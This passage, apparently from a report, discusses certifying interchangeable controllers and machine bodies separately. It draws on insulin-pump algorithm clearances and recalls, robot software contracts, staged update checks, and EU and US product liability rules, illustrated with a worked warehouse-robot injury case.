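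The wait for a pump that used the algorithm lasted nearly 14 months, until 13 March 2024, the clearance date in Innolitics' *K234055* (2024). But DEKA, the pump's developer, had put its own version of the algorithm inside the pump instead of connecting it to Tidepool's app. Sequel Med Tech sells the combination as twiist, which Tidepool says uses an "equivalent version" of the Tidepool Loop algorithm. A controller designed to work with many pumps therefore reached patients built into a single pump. FDA clearance had made other pairings possible, but pump companies still had to want them.

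Sensors have been easier to interchange. When the FDA cleared DEKA's twiist pump, it worked only with the Dexcom G6. The American Diabetes Association now lists three sensors for it, each from a different company.

### Moving the evidence from a phone to a pump

DEKA rewrote the software in another programming language and ran it on a different processor. To rely on Tidepool's clinical data, it then had to show that the new version behaved like the original. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for DEKA Loop describes three main comparisons.

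| Test | Amount | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed inputs, comparing doses and intermediate calculations | 25 sets of inputs | 99.99% overall |
| Simulated patient facing meals, exercise and sensor errors | 15 scenarios of 24 hours | 99.76% to 100% |
| Simulated patient with random inputs | About 1 million days | Equivalent on 99.76% of days |

In the last row, about 2,400 simulated days remain on which the two versions did not perform equivalently. DEKA reviewed all of them and attributed them to tiny rounding differences that occasionally moved a value across a threshold. For example, if the controller suspends insulin whenever it predicts glucose below 70, a prediction of 69.9999 stops the pump and one of 70.0001 does not. The two versions can then diverge for hours, although both follow the same rule.

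The helicopter weight-estimation project avoided this problem by requiring identical output down to the last bit. DEKA could accept small differences because its engineers could trace each one and judge whether the dose still made sense. This would be harder with a neural network, whose intermediate values usually have no clinical meaning.

Tidepool Loop's clinical data, which the software comparison allowed DEKA Loop to rely on, came from an observational study of 872 people using DIY Loop. Only 175 of them were in Tidepool Loop's intended population and had used its permitted settings at least 90% of the time, and the study had no control group. The FDA said that Tidepool Loop's clinical performance in a broader population remained uncertain, and that DEKA Loop had the same uncertainty because it relied on the same study. The agency planned to order a study of DEKA Loop in use.

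### Recalls caused by a pairing

Clearing the devices separately has not prevented faults in particular combinations. In August 2025, Tandem began recalling pumps running its Control-IQ+ controller. When the pump was paired with a Dexcom G7 sensor, a software defect could trigger an unexpected insulin dose and cause hypoglycaemia, according to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0232-2026*. RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026* (2025) lists the quantity as 122,958. In March 2026, Beta Bionics began a recall because two versions of its iLet pump software could delay readings from the same model of sensor, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026).

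Because of another defect, a Tandem pump could get the glucose trend wrong after a lost connection if the reading at the start or end of the gap was above 255 mg/dL. The FDA attributes this to a change in the software's design. The special controls already require tests of lost connections, but a test with normal glucose would not have revealed the defect.

The host phone has caused problems too. According to the FDA, one Tandem app had trouble pairing with the pump when the phone was set to a right-to-left language. Another app repeatedly crashed and restarted, and the resulting Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery enough that the pump could shut down.

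Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries* calls this the most serious class of recall. Like Concorde's tyres, the app could do harm in a way unrelated to its normal function, and it had not requested a wrong dose.

### Why insulin is easier than driving

An insulin controller depends mainly on one measurement, glucose, and has one actuator, the pump. Its designers can describe a sensor's errors with a few percentages, but there is no similarly short description of how a new camera position affects a driving module.

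Glucose also changes slowly. A two-second message delay hardly affects a controller that acts every five minutes, but a van at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in two seconds. If the controller stops working, the pump can return to a rate that a clinician has preset for the patient, whereas a van on a motorway has no equally simple fallback.

The strongest advantage of insulin pumps is that changing the pump does not change how a patient's body responds to insulin, whereas a new robot arm changes what the controller has to move. Patients differ greatly, but clinical evidence can still carry over between pumps that deliver accurately. Researchers also understand the body's response to insulin well enough to simulate it, which is how DEKA could test a million simulated days.

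Tidepool Loop also has limited authority. It adjusts the background flow of insulin by itself, but the user has to confirm any extra dose it recommends. A driving module has to steer without a person confirming each turn of the wheel.

### Six requirements for robots and vehicles

The insulin rules, together with the accidents and experiments in other fields, suggest what a scheme for robots and vehicles would need.

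| Requirement | In the insulin rules | For the driving module |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-readable contract | Interface specifications and named compatible devices | A file of units, frames of reference, delays and guarantees that software checks before the vehicle moves |
| Declared family of bodies | Sensors and pumps that meet the controller's specifications | Stated ranges of mass, camera height, braking and delay |
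| Monitor specific to the body | Pump detects blockages and handles lost commands safely | Monitor set for the vehicle's own braking and load |
| Integration test for every pairing | Specific test plan for each sensor and pump | Trials of the module in the van and again in the bus |
| Field reports to the supplier | Event logs and a written division of duties | Shared records of takeovers, faults and collisions |
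| Rules for updates | Validated update mechanism and limits on changes without review | Agreed tests before a new version reaches any vehicle |

A contract is most useful if the machine enforces it. DEKA Loop won't work with a pump or sensor that DEKA hasn't validated. A driving module could read the camera height from the bus's configuration file and not start if the height is 2.4 metres. Because that file could contain a wrong entry, the module would still need a safeguard such as a measurement at the factory or a calibration check each time the vehicle starts.

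The supplier needs evidence from the whole family of bodies it declares. With four properties, each set to its highest or lowest permitted value, there are 16 combinations to test, at least in simulation. Testing each property by itself would take fewer runs but could miss interactions. In the bus, for example, the effects of the wrong camera height and the weak brakes cancelled each other out. For a learned controller, even these 16 combinations may not include the worst case, so the supplier should also search for it within the permitted ranges.

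Even with a monitor configured for the vehicle, the controller and vehicle still need to be tested together, since the Dexcom G7 recalls involved devices that had each gone through FDA review.

Field reports become more valuable as more machines share a controller. Suppose a fault occurs once in 100,000 hours of operation, and each vehicle maker has 100 vehicles that run ten hours a day. One maker would see the fault about every 100 days, but eight makers together would see it every 12 or 13 days. The makers benefit only if each one reports to the supplier and the supplier warns the others. Companies can fail to do this even when the law requires it. In 2026, the FDA sent Beta Bionics a warning letter about its handling of complaints of severe low and high blood sugar, as MedTech Dive reported.

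### A contract with six fields

*ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a machine-readable contract for software in robots built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework through which modules exchange data. An embodied capability module (ECM) is a package that gives a robot one ability, such as navigation or grasping.

ROS modules normally declare the types of message they send and receive. The contract adds five fields to this, and the evidence for the fields varies:

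| Field | Example of a conflict | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | One module gives positions relative to the robot's base, another expects them relative to the camera | Predicts real faults, though simpler checks find some of them |
| Behaviour | A planner expects position updates faster than they arrive | Adds little to checks already in ROS 2 |
| Resources | Two modules both need sole control of the same hardware | Strongest, and simpler checks miss these faults |
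| Permissions | A handover module needs to work close to people, but the robot's policy forbids it | No documented faults yet |
| Recovery | One module retries after a failure while another expects a retreat | No documented faults yet |
| Version | An update changes a named part of the interface that another module uses | Predicts real faults when the change is documented |

An update can break a robot without changing any message types, so an ordinary check of those types would accept it. In one of the paper's examples, a new grasping module takes the same inputs as the old one but needs a graphics processor. After a failed grasp, it also tries a different one, while the old module repeated the same grasp with more force.

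Qin and colleagues tested the idea on integration faults that other people had documented. They reconstructed each module's contract from its published interface and froze the checking program beforehand so that they couldn't adjust it to fit the answers. The program predicted 10 of 32 faults (31%) in one collection and 10 of 16 (63%) in another, while no simpler check found more than 19% in either. It raised no false alarms on the combinations known to work, and the team reproduced three of the predicted failures in a running ROS 2 system.

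These results are encouraging for a check that needs no robot, but the program missed more than half of the 48 faults. Because the collections are so small, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 16% to 50% in the first collection and from 35% to 85% in the second. The researchers also wrote the contracts themselves, and a supplier with less time or skill might write worse ones.

The larger gap is that the contract describes what a module exposes to other software but not the robot's joints, sensors or control laws. Qin and colleagues argue that a contract should transfer to another robot that uses the same interface vocabulary, but they have not demonstrated this. The Piper arm could satisfy all six fields even though X-VLA did so badly on it. A contract for a learned controller would also need to state the declared family of bodies and the failure rates measured across that family.

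### Which evidence survives retraining

When a supplier retrains its module, evidence that doesn't depend on the network's weights remains valid.

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Audits of how the supplier manages data and reviews tests | Still valid |
| Definitions of units, frames of reference and messages | Still valid if a check confirms that nothing has changed |
| Measurements of the vehicle's braking and mass | Still valid |
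| Proof that the monitor and backup keep the vehicle safe | Still valid, since it doesn't depend on the controller |
| Time the network takes to compute a command | Measure again if the network's size or structure has changed |
| Failure rates in each situation | Measure again |
| Trials in each body | Repeat at least in part |

DEKA's comparison with Tidepool Loop doesn't solve this problem. DEKA wanted two programs that behaved identically, so every difference was a possible fault. A supplier retrains a network to change its behaviour, and comparing outputs alone cannot separate the improvements from new mistakes.

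An average can also hide worse performance on one body. Suppose a network finds 95% of pedestrians, both overall and in images from the bus. After retraining, the overall figure rises to 96%, but the bus figure falls to 85%. This can happen if bus images make up only 5% of the test set and the network now finds 96.6% of pedestrians in the rest. The supplier would see an improvement, even though the network would fail to detect three times as many pedestrians in bus images as before. An update therefore needs a separate pass mark for each body.

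### Introducing a new version in stages

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, treat every new version as a candidate that has to earn its place in the robot. They apply four checks:

- Interface: can the rest of the robot's software still call the module?
- Policy: do the existing safety rules still constrain it well enough?
- Behaviour: has it started to act in undesirable ways?
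- Recovery: can the robot still stop safely or return to the old version?

The candidate controller first runs in isolation, then in shadow mode while the old version keeps control. If it passes, the robot activates it, monitors it and can switch back to the old version.

The team tested this on a simulated robot arm, with six rounds of upgrades and 15 random starting conditions. They compared it with simply installing each new version.

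| | Immediate installation | Staged checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activations | 60% by the last round | None in any round |

The staged checks lowered task success by 5.5 percentage points, a reduction many operators would accept for the added safety. Shadow mode revealed 40% of the harmful changes that tests in isolation had missed.

The experiment does not yet show that the method would protect a real machine. It had 15 runs of six rounds each, or 90 rounds of upgrades. Even 90 independent upgrades without an unsafe activation would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate of unsafe activations was below about 3.3%. The four kinds of harmful upgrade tested (changed interfaces, excessive permissions, unsafe behaviour and weakened recovery) also closely match the four checks, so the experiment provides little evidence about kinds of fault the designers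 did not expect.

Switching back worked in 79.8% of the cases where behaviour deteriorated after activation. A moving vehicle would need its monitor and backup to cover the remaining fifth or so. Shadow mode has the same limit as replaying recorded video, because the new version's commands don't move the machine.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Under a law Congress passed in December 2022, the FDA can authorise planned device updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, the plan describes the intended changes and how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission, but changes outside the plan may need one.

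For the driving module, such a plan might allow the supplier to retrain the network to see better in rain. The network's structure, the meaning of its outputs and the operational design domain (ODD) would stay the same, and the delay would have to stay below 300 milliseconds. The share of pedestrians detected could fall by no more than one percentage point in any listed situation, in any body. If a new version failed any of these tests, vehicles would keep the old one.

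The pass mark makes the plan hard to follow because it requires so much test data. Detecting a fall from 95% to 94% takes about 8,100 pedestrians for each version in each situation, according to the formula for comparing two success rates. Running both versions on the same images would reduce the number, but the supplier would still need a large test set for every body and could not train on those images.

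The FDA's 510(k) database lists no authorised plan of this kind for Tidepool Loop. The procedures the FDA reviewed for adding pumps served a similar purpose, since departing from them could require a new submission, but they covered changes of pump rather than changes to the algorithm. A robot supplier could cover both kinds of change by stating which bodies it may add, how it may retrain the network, and what it must test after each.

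### What separate certificates would cost

Suppose an industry has five controllers and eight bodies, and customers want all 40 pairings. In invented units, certifying each pairing as a whole system costs 12, or 480 for all of them. Certifying the 13 controllers and bodies separately costs 10 each, or 130, but each pairing still needs an integration check.

| Cost of one check | Certificates and checks | Whole-system certification |
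|---|---|---|
| 2 | 210 | 480 |
| 5 | 330 | 480 |
| 8.75 | 480 | 480 |
| 9 | 490 | 480 |

Separate certificates save more than half the cost if a check is quick, and nothing if it is almost as thorough as a full certification. With n controllers and m bodies, they are cheaper when a check costs less than

12 − 10·(1/n + 1/m)

This is 8.75 for five controllers and eight bodies, but only 2 for two of each, because the cost of the certificates is spread over fewer pairings.

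Customers also have to use enough of the pairings. If a check costs 2, separate certificates for all 13 products pay off only once customers use more than 13 of the 40 pairings. Tidepool had a cleared controller but no pump for nearly 14 months, so the certificate it had paid for saved it nothing during that time.

Checking a learned controller is unlikely to be quick. In the earlier calculation, detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 80% took about 11 hours of robot time per task. With ten tasks per pairing, the 40 pairings would need about 4,400 hours.

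Updates make separate certificates more attractive, because the bodies' certificates stay valid. If a supplier retrains one controller, recertifying it costs 10 units and checking it in eight bodies costs 2 units each, for a total of 26. Recertifying all eight combinations as whole systems would cost 96. Even if each check cost 9 units, the separate route would cost 82.

To save more by checking each update in only two of the eight bodies, a supplier would need evidence that the other six respond the same way. X-VLA's very different results on two new arms give little reason to assume they do.

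## Who is legally responsible for the combination

If a company skips an integration check or does it badly, somebody may be hurt. Approval law determines who must show that a machine is safe before it goes on sale, and liability law determines who pays after an injury. A supplier may owe compensation even if its controller has a valid approval, and lacking approval does not by itself make it liable.

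American authorities already accept some parts separately, through the FAA's letters for reusable software and the FDA's device types for insulin systems. European machinery law also allows a learned component to have its own certificate, but only if the component's purpose is to protect people.

### A certificate for the monitor but not the controller

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (the Machinery Regulation) applies from 20 January 2027. It covers warehouse robots, factory robots and many other machines, but not road vehicles or aircraft. It lets a company sell a "safety component" separately with its own CE marking, which is the maker's statement that the product meets EU requirements. The component can be software. It must be meant to perform a safety function, its failure must endanger people, and the machine must be able to work without it or with an ordinary part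 in its place.

A learned person detector that stops a warehouse robot fits this definition, because the robot can still drive without it. The controller that steers the robot usually doesn't fit, because the robot can't drive without it. A supplier could argue that a conventional controller might replace the learned one, but it would also have to show that it designed its product to protect people and not just to move goods. EU law therefore offers a separate certificate for something like a host monitor, but generally not for the controller it monitors.

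Safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning face stricter checks. An independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine them, as the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm. If the maker chooses a type examination, the certificate lasts at most five years. Any change that could affect the component's conformity needs additional approval, so a supplier that retrains its detector would probably have to return to the assessor.

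Intertek (2025) points out that the regulation does not define "self-evolving" and warns that the term may cover far more than technologists expect. Many suppliers fix a network's weights before selling it, and it is unclear whether such a network counts as self-evolving. If it doesn't, the person detector falls into another category, where makers can assess their own products if they fully apply harmonised standards (European standards that the EU recognises for this purpose). The official guide to the regulation was still in preparation in April 2026.

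A robot maker that builds a learned safety function into its own machine also needs an examination by a notified body. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026), the guidance agreed by the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, limits that examination to the embedded system. In a robot that relies on learned vision to avoid people, the notified body would examine the vision system, while the maker might assess the brakes itself, even though the delay from camera image to braking force depends on both.

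### Machines sold incomplete

The Machinery Regulation has another category, partly completed machinery, for assemblies that cannot perform a specific task until somebody builds them into a machine. A robot arm without a tool is a typical example. The maker signs a declaration of incorporation listing the safety requirements the product already meets. The declaration can leave out requirements that can only be met when the final machine is built.

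The maker must also supply assembly instructions that state the conditions for incorporating the product correctly. These conditions are assumptions of use with legal force. If the product is autonomous, the technical file must describe its capabilities, limitations and testing where appropriate. The declaration must state that nobody may put the product into service until the final machine has its own declaration of conformity. This declaration is the closest equivalent in EU machinery law to a conditional certificate.

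A learned controller may not qualify as partly completed machinery, which has to be "an assembly". A controller sold with its computer, motors and brakes fits that description much better than a file of network weights. Software that is neither a safety component nor part of an assembly appears to fall outside the regulation, so its supplier would have no duties under it. A robot maker that needed to know the software's delay limit would have to obtain it by contract.

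The body, by contrast, may count as a complete machine even without its controller, because the definition of machinery includes an assembly that lacks only the software for the application its maker intended. A company that sells a robot body for warehouse work and leaves the buyer to load the controller may therefore be responsible for the whole robot.

Replacing the controller later can shift that responsibility. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" legally becomes the manufacturer, except consumers who modify their own machines for their own use. A modification is substantial only if the original maker did not foresee or plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new protective devices that involve changing the safety control system or extra measures for stability or strength. For example, if a warehouse company installs a controller that drives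 its robots faster, and has to add a scanner and rewire the safety system, the company becomes the manufacturer unless the robots' maker had planned for that controller. A maker that advertises interchangeable controllers may therefore keep more responsibility than one that never planned for them.

ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, divides the work in a similar way. Part 1 of the 2025 edition is for robot makers and treats the robot as an incomplete machine. Part 2 is for integrators, who add the tool, the task and the surrounding guards. The 2025 edition refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because whether a robot can safely work beside people depends on what it holds, how fast it moves and what it is doing.

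The robot maker supplies stopping times and distances, and the integrator uses them to position guards and scanners. The usual calculation assumes a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, so if the finished robot takes 0.2 seconds longer to stop than the maker stated, the scanner has to detect the person 32 centimetres further away. The standard is voluntary, but a court could use it as evidence of what a careful integrator would have done.

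### What the AI Act no longer covers

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components in products that need an outside assessment. The Act defines a safety component more broadly than machinery law does. Its definition includes any component whose failure endangers people, so it would cover a controller that steers a robot.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

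The most relevant part of the Act for a separately sold controller is the European Commission's *Article 25*, which divides duties between companies. A manufacturer that sells a product containing high-risk AI under its own name becomes the AI's "provider", the company with the main duties. The provider and its supplier must agree in writing on what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system also becomes its provider, and the previous provider must tell it about known limitations and failure modes. The Omnibus added fines for companies that break these rules.

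Article 25 no longer applies to machinery. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation to the part of the Act that already covered cars and aircraft, where the high-risk duties take effect only through each sector's own laws. The Commission must write many of those duties into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028, including the technical requirements for high-risk AI and the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, but Article 25 is not among them. Medical devices remain directly under the Act. The supplier of a high-risk AI controller for an insulin pump will have a legal duty to agree with the pump maker on what information to share, while the supplier of a warehouse robot's controller may have no such duty.

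Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the move because workers can be killed or seriously injured when AI in a machine fails. A website's commentary, *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, answers that the protection is "not dropped, it is relocated". That is a fair description of the requirements on the Commission's list, if the Commission meets its deadline, but not of Article 25.

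### Approving a headlamp and approving a driver

Under EU vehicle law, authorities can approve a component, such as a headlamp, independently of any vehicle. They can also approve a separate technical unit, such as a replacement exhaust silencer, on its own, but only for specified types of vehicle. A system approval covers equipment as installed in a type of vehicle, and whole-vehicle approval covers the complete vehicle.

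A headlamp can be approved on its own because engineers can measure its beam on a bench. A driving module is more like a separate technical unit, since its maker could test it in the van and the bus and list both vehicles. But the UN rules on automated driving apply only to whole vehicles, so the supplier cannot get approval for the module without a vehicle.

European law divides duties among companies that build a vehicle in stages, for example when one makes a basic van and another turns it into an ambulance. Each company is responsible for what it adds and for any approved part it modifies. A company that added a driving module to a finished van could fit into this scheme, but it would still need approval for the resulting vehicle.

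In the United States, makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the government doesn't approve cars before sale. The safety regulator, NHTSA, can order a recall if it finds a defect. American law distinguishes vehicles from equipment, and NHTSA counts software as equipment. In November 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the robotaxi company Cruise recalled 950 of its driving systems as equipment. Tesla, which makes both the car and the software, recalled more than 360,000 vehicles in February 2023 over its driver-assistance software.

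Classing software as equipment does not release the carmaker from responsibility for it. If the equipment was in the car when it was first sold, the law treats a defect in the equipment as a defect in the car, and treats the carmaker as the equipment's manufacturer. If several carmakers have installed the same defective equipment, the supplier must report the defect and each carmaker must report its affected vehicles. An interchangeable driving module would need this kind of reporting.

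### A robot that stops too late

Suppose a supplier sells a learned controller for warehouse robots. Its manual sets a 0.2-second limit on the delay from camera image to braking force. A robot maker installs a slower computer, which raises the delay to 0.4 seconds, and sells the robot in the EU in 2027.

The robot drives at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². The controller uses a stopping distance of 1.4 metres, so it starts an emergency stop 1.4 metres from a worker who is standing still. The robot travels 0.8 metres before the brakes act, has 0.6 metres left, and hits the worker at about 1.3 m/s, breaking the worker's leg. If the brakes had acted after 0.2 seconds, the robot would have stopped just in time.

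Under the Machinery Regulation, the robot maker is responsible to the authorities for the whole robot because it signed the declaration of conformity. Its risk assessment should have included the delay. Authorities can require the maker to fix or recall the robots, whatever the supplier did.

The worker's claim for compensation falls under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. The worker has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anybody was careless. DataGuidance's *EU*, a notice of the directive's publication, reports that developers of software, including AI, count as manufacturers. The makers of a defective product and of a defective component can both be liable, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

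The robot is defective because it cannot stop in time. Whether the controller is also defective depends largely on what the supplier wrote:

- **The manual states the limit clearly.** The controller worked as described, so it is probably not defective. The robot maker pays.
- **The manual gives no limit.** A court assessing a product considers its labelling and the foreseeable effects of products connected to it. The supplier could have foreseen a slower computer, so the controller may be defective too. The worker can then claim the full amount from either company, and the two companies divide the cost afterwards.
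- **The manual gives the wrong limit.** If the robot also fails to stop with a delay of 0.15 seconds, the supplier has misled the robot maker. Both may have to compensate the worker, but the robot maker has a good case for recovering the money from the supplier.

The robot maker's own documents also matter, because the directive gives a component maker a defence if the defect comes from the design of the final product or from the final manufacturer's instructions. An email in which the robot maker specified the slower computer could help the supplier even if the manual gave no limit.

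A written limit isn't a complete defence. The Machinery Regulation requires makers to try first to remove a hazard, then to protect people from it, and only then to warn about any risk that remains. This order also applies to partly completed machinery. The controller could measure the delay itself and disable driving if it exceeded 0.2 seconds. If that check would have cost little to add, a court might find the controller defective without it, even though the limit was in the manual.

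The table compares the case with similar ones under other rules. It shows only the likely result, because no court has yet applied the new EU laws to such a case.

| Rules | Who answers if the limit was in writing | Who answers if it was not |
|---|---|---|
| EU machinery law | Robot maker | Robot maker, and the supplier if it sold the controller as part of partly completed machinery |
| EU product liability | Robot maker in most cases | Robot maker and possibly the supplier |
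| AI Act, for a medical pump from August 2028 | Pump maker | Pump maker, and both companies risk a fine if they had no written agreement |
| UN vehicle approval | Vehicle maker | Vehicle maker |
| US vehicle recalls | Vehicle maker | Vehicle maker, and possibly the supplier if several makers use the module |
| ISO 10218, for a factory robot | Integrator | Integrator, and the robot maker for leaving out information it should have supplied |

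The maker of the finished machine answers in every row, and the written limit mainly affects whether the supplier has to answer as well.

Liability also depends on when and where the product was sold. The directive applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to adopt national laws to carry it out (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*). Baird (2026) reported in September that three countries had finished and twelve more had draft laws. In a country that misses the deadline, the worker may have to rely on older national law, because a directive does not by itself create duties for private companies.

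### Whether responsibility slips between companies

Separate certificates could make it easier for each company to blame the other. A supplier might protect itself with a long list of assumptions. If it lists 50, and each has an independent 98% chance of holding, all 50 will hold in only about 36% of robots. After most accidents, the supplier could then point to at least one that failed. That would not excuse a defect if the failed assumption had nothing to do with the injury, but it could make the dispute longer and more expensive.

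Under Article 25, a company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one can normally get documentation and technical access from the original provider. The provider doesn't have to give this help if it clearly stated that its system must not be made high-risk. The developer of a general robot model can therefore use one sentence in its licence to avoid helping a pump maker, leaving the pump maker responsible for a network it cannot inspect.

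Responsibility can also fall on the person with the least control over the design. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The operator, whom Uber had relied on to make up for the disabled emergency braking, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The criminal case is only part of the outcome, since Uber also reached a settlement with members of the victim's family.

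Written assumptions give investigators something definite to check. In the warehouse, an engineer can measure a delay of 0.4 seconds and compare it with the written limit of 0.2. Without that limit, the companies would have to argue about what each should have expected. Certifying only whole machines doesn't remove the need for assumptions. Boeing was responsible for the complete 737 MAX, yet its safety assessment relied on assumptions about pilots that proved wrong.

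This works only if the wording is precise. A requirement of "at most 0.2 seconds from image capture to full braking force" would settle the warehouse case, but "adequate response time" would not. Investigators also need records. The Machinery Regulation requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year, but only so that makers can show authorities that the machine conforms. A robot maker that wants to use such data in a dispute with its supplier should say so in the contract.

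Lawmakers can also prevent gaps by making one company responsible in advance. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each authorised self-driving vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", which may be the carmaker or the software developer and is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself.

Even with separate certificates, an injured person would probably have someone to claim compensation from, because under these rules the maker of the finished machine remains responsible. The greater danger is that this maker will lack the information it needs to prevent the injury. EU machinery law may not require a company that supplies only software to disclose the software's limits, so a small robot maker buying from a large AI company would depend on its own bargaining power to learn them.

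Written assumptions also help less when the supplier doesn't know what its network has learned. Suppose the controller detects standing workers reliably but often misses crouching ones, because few people crouch in its training data. If the supplier hasn't noticed this weakness, it can't warn of it in the manual. The robot maker would still be liable for a defective robot, and the supplier could be liable for a defective controller. In many EU countries, a company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence would probably fail here, because a simple test with crouching people would have revealed the problem.
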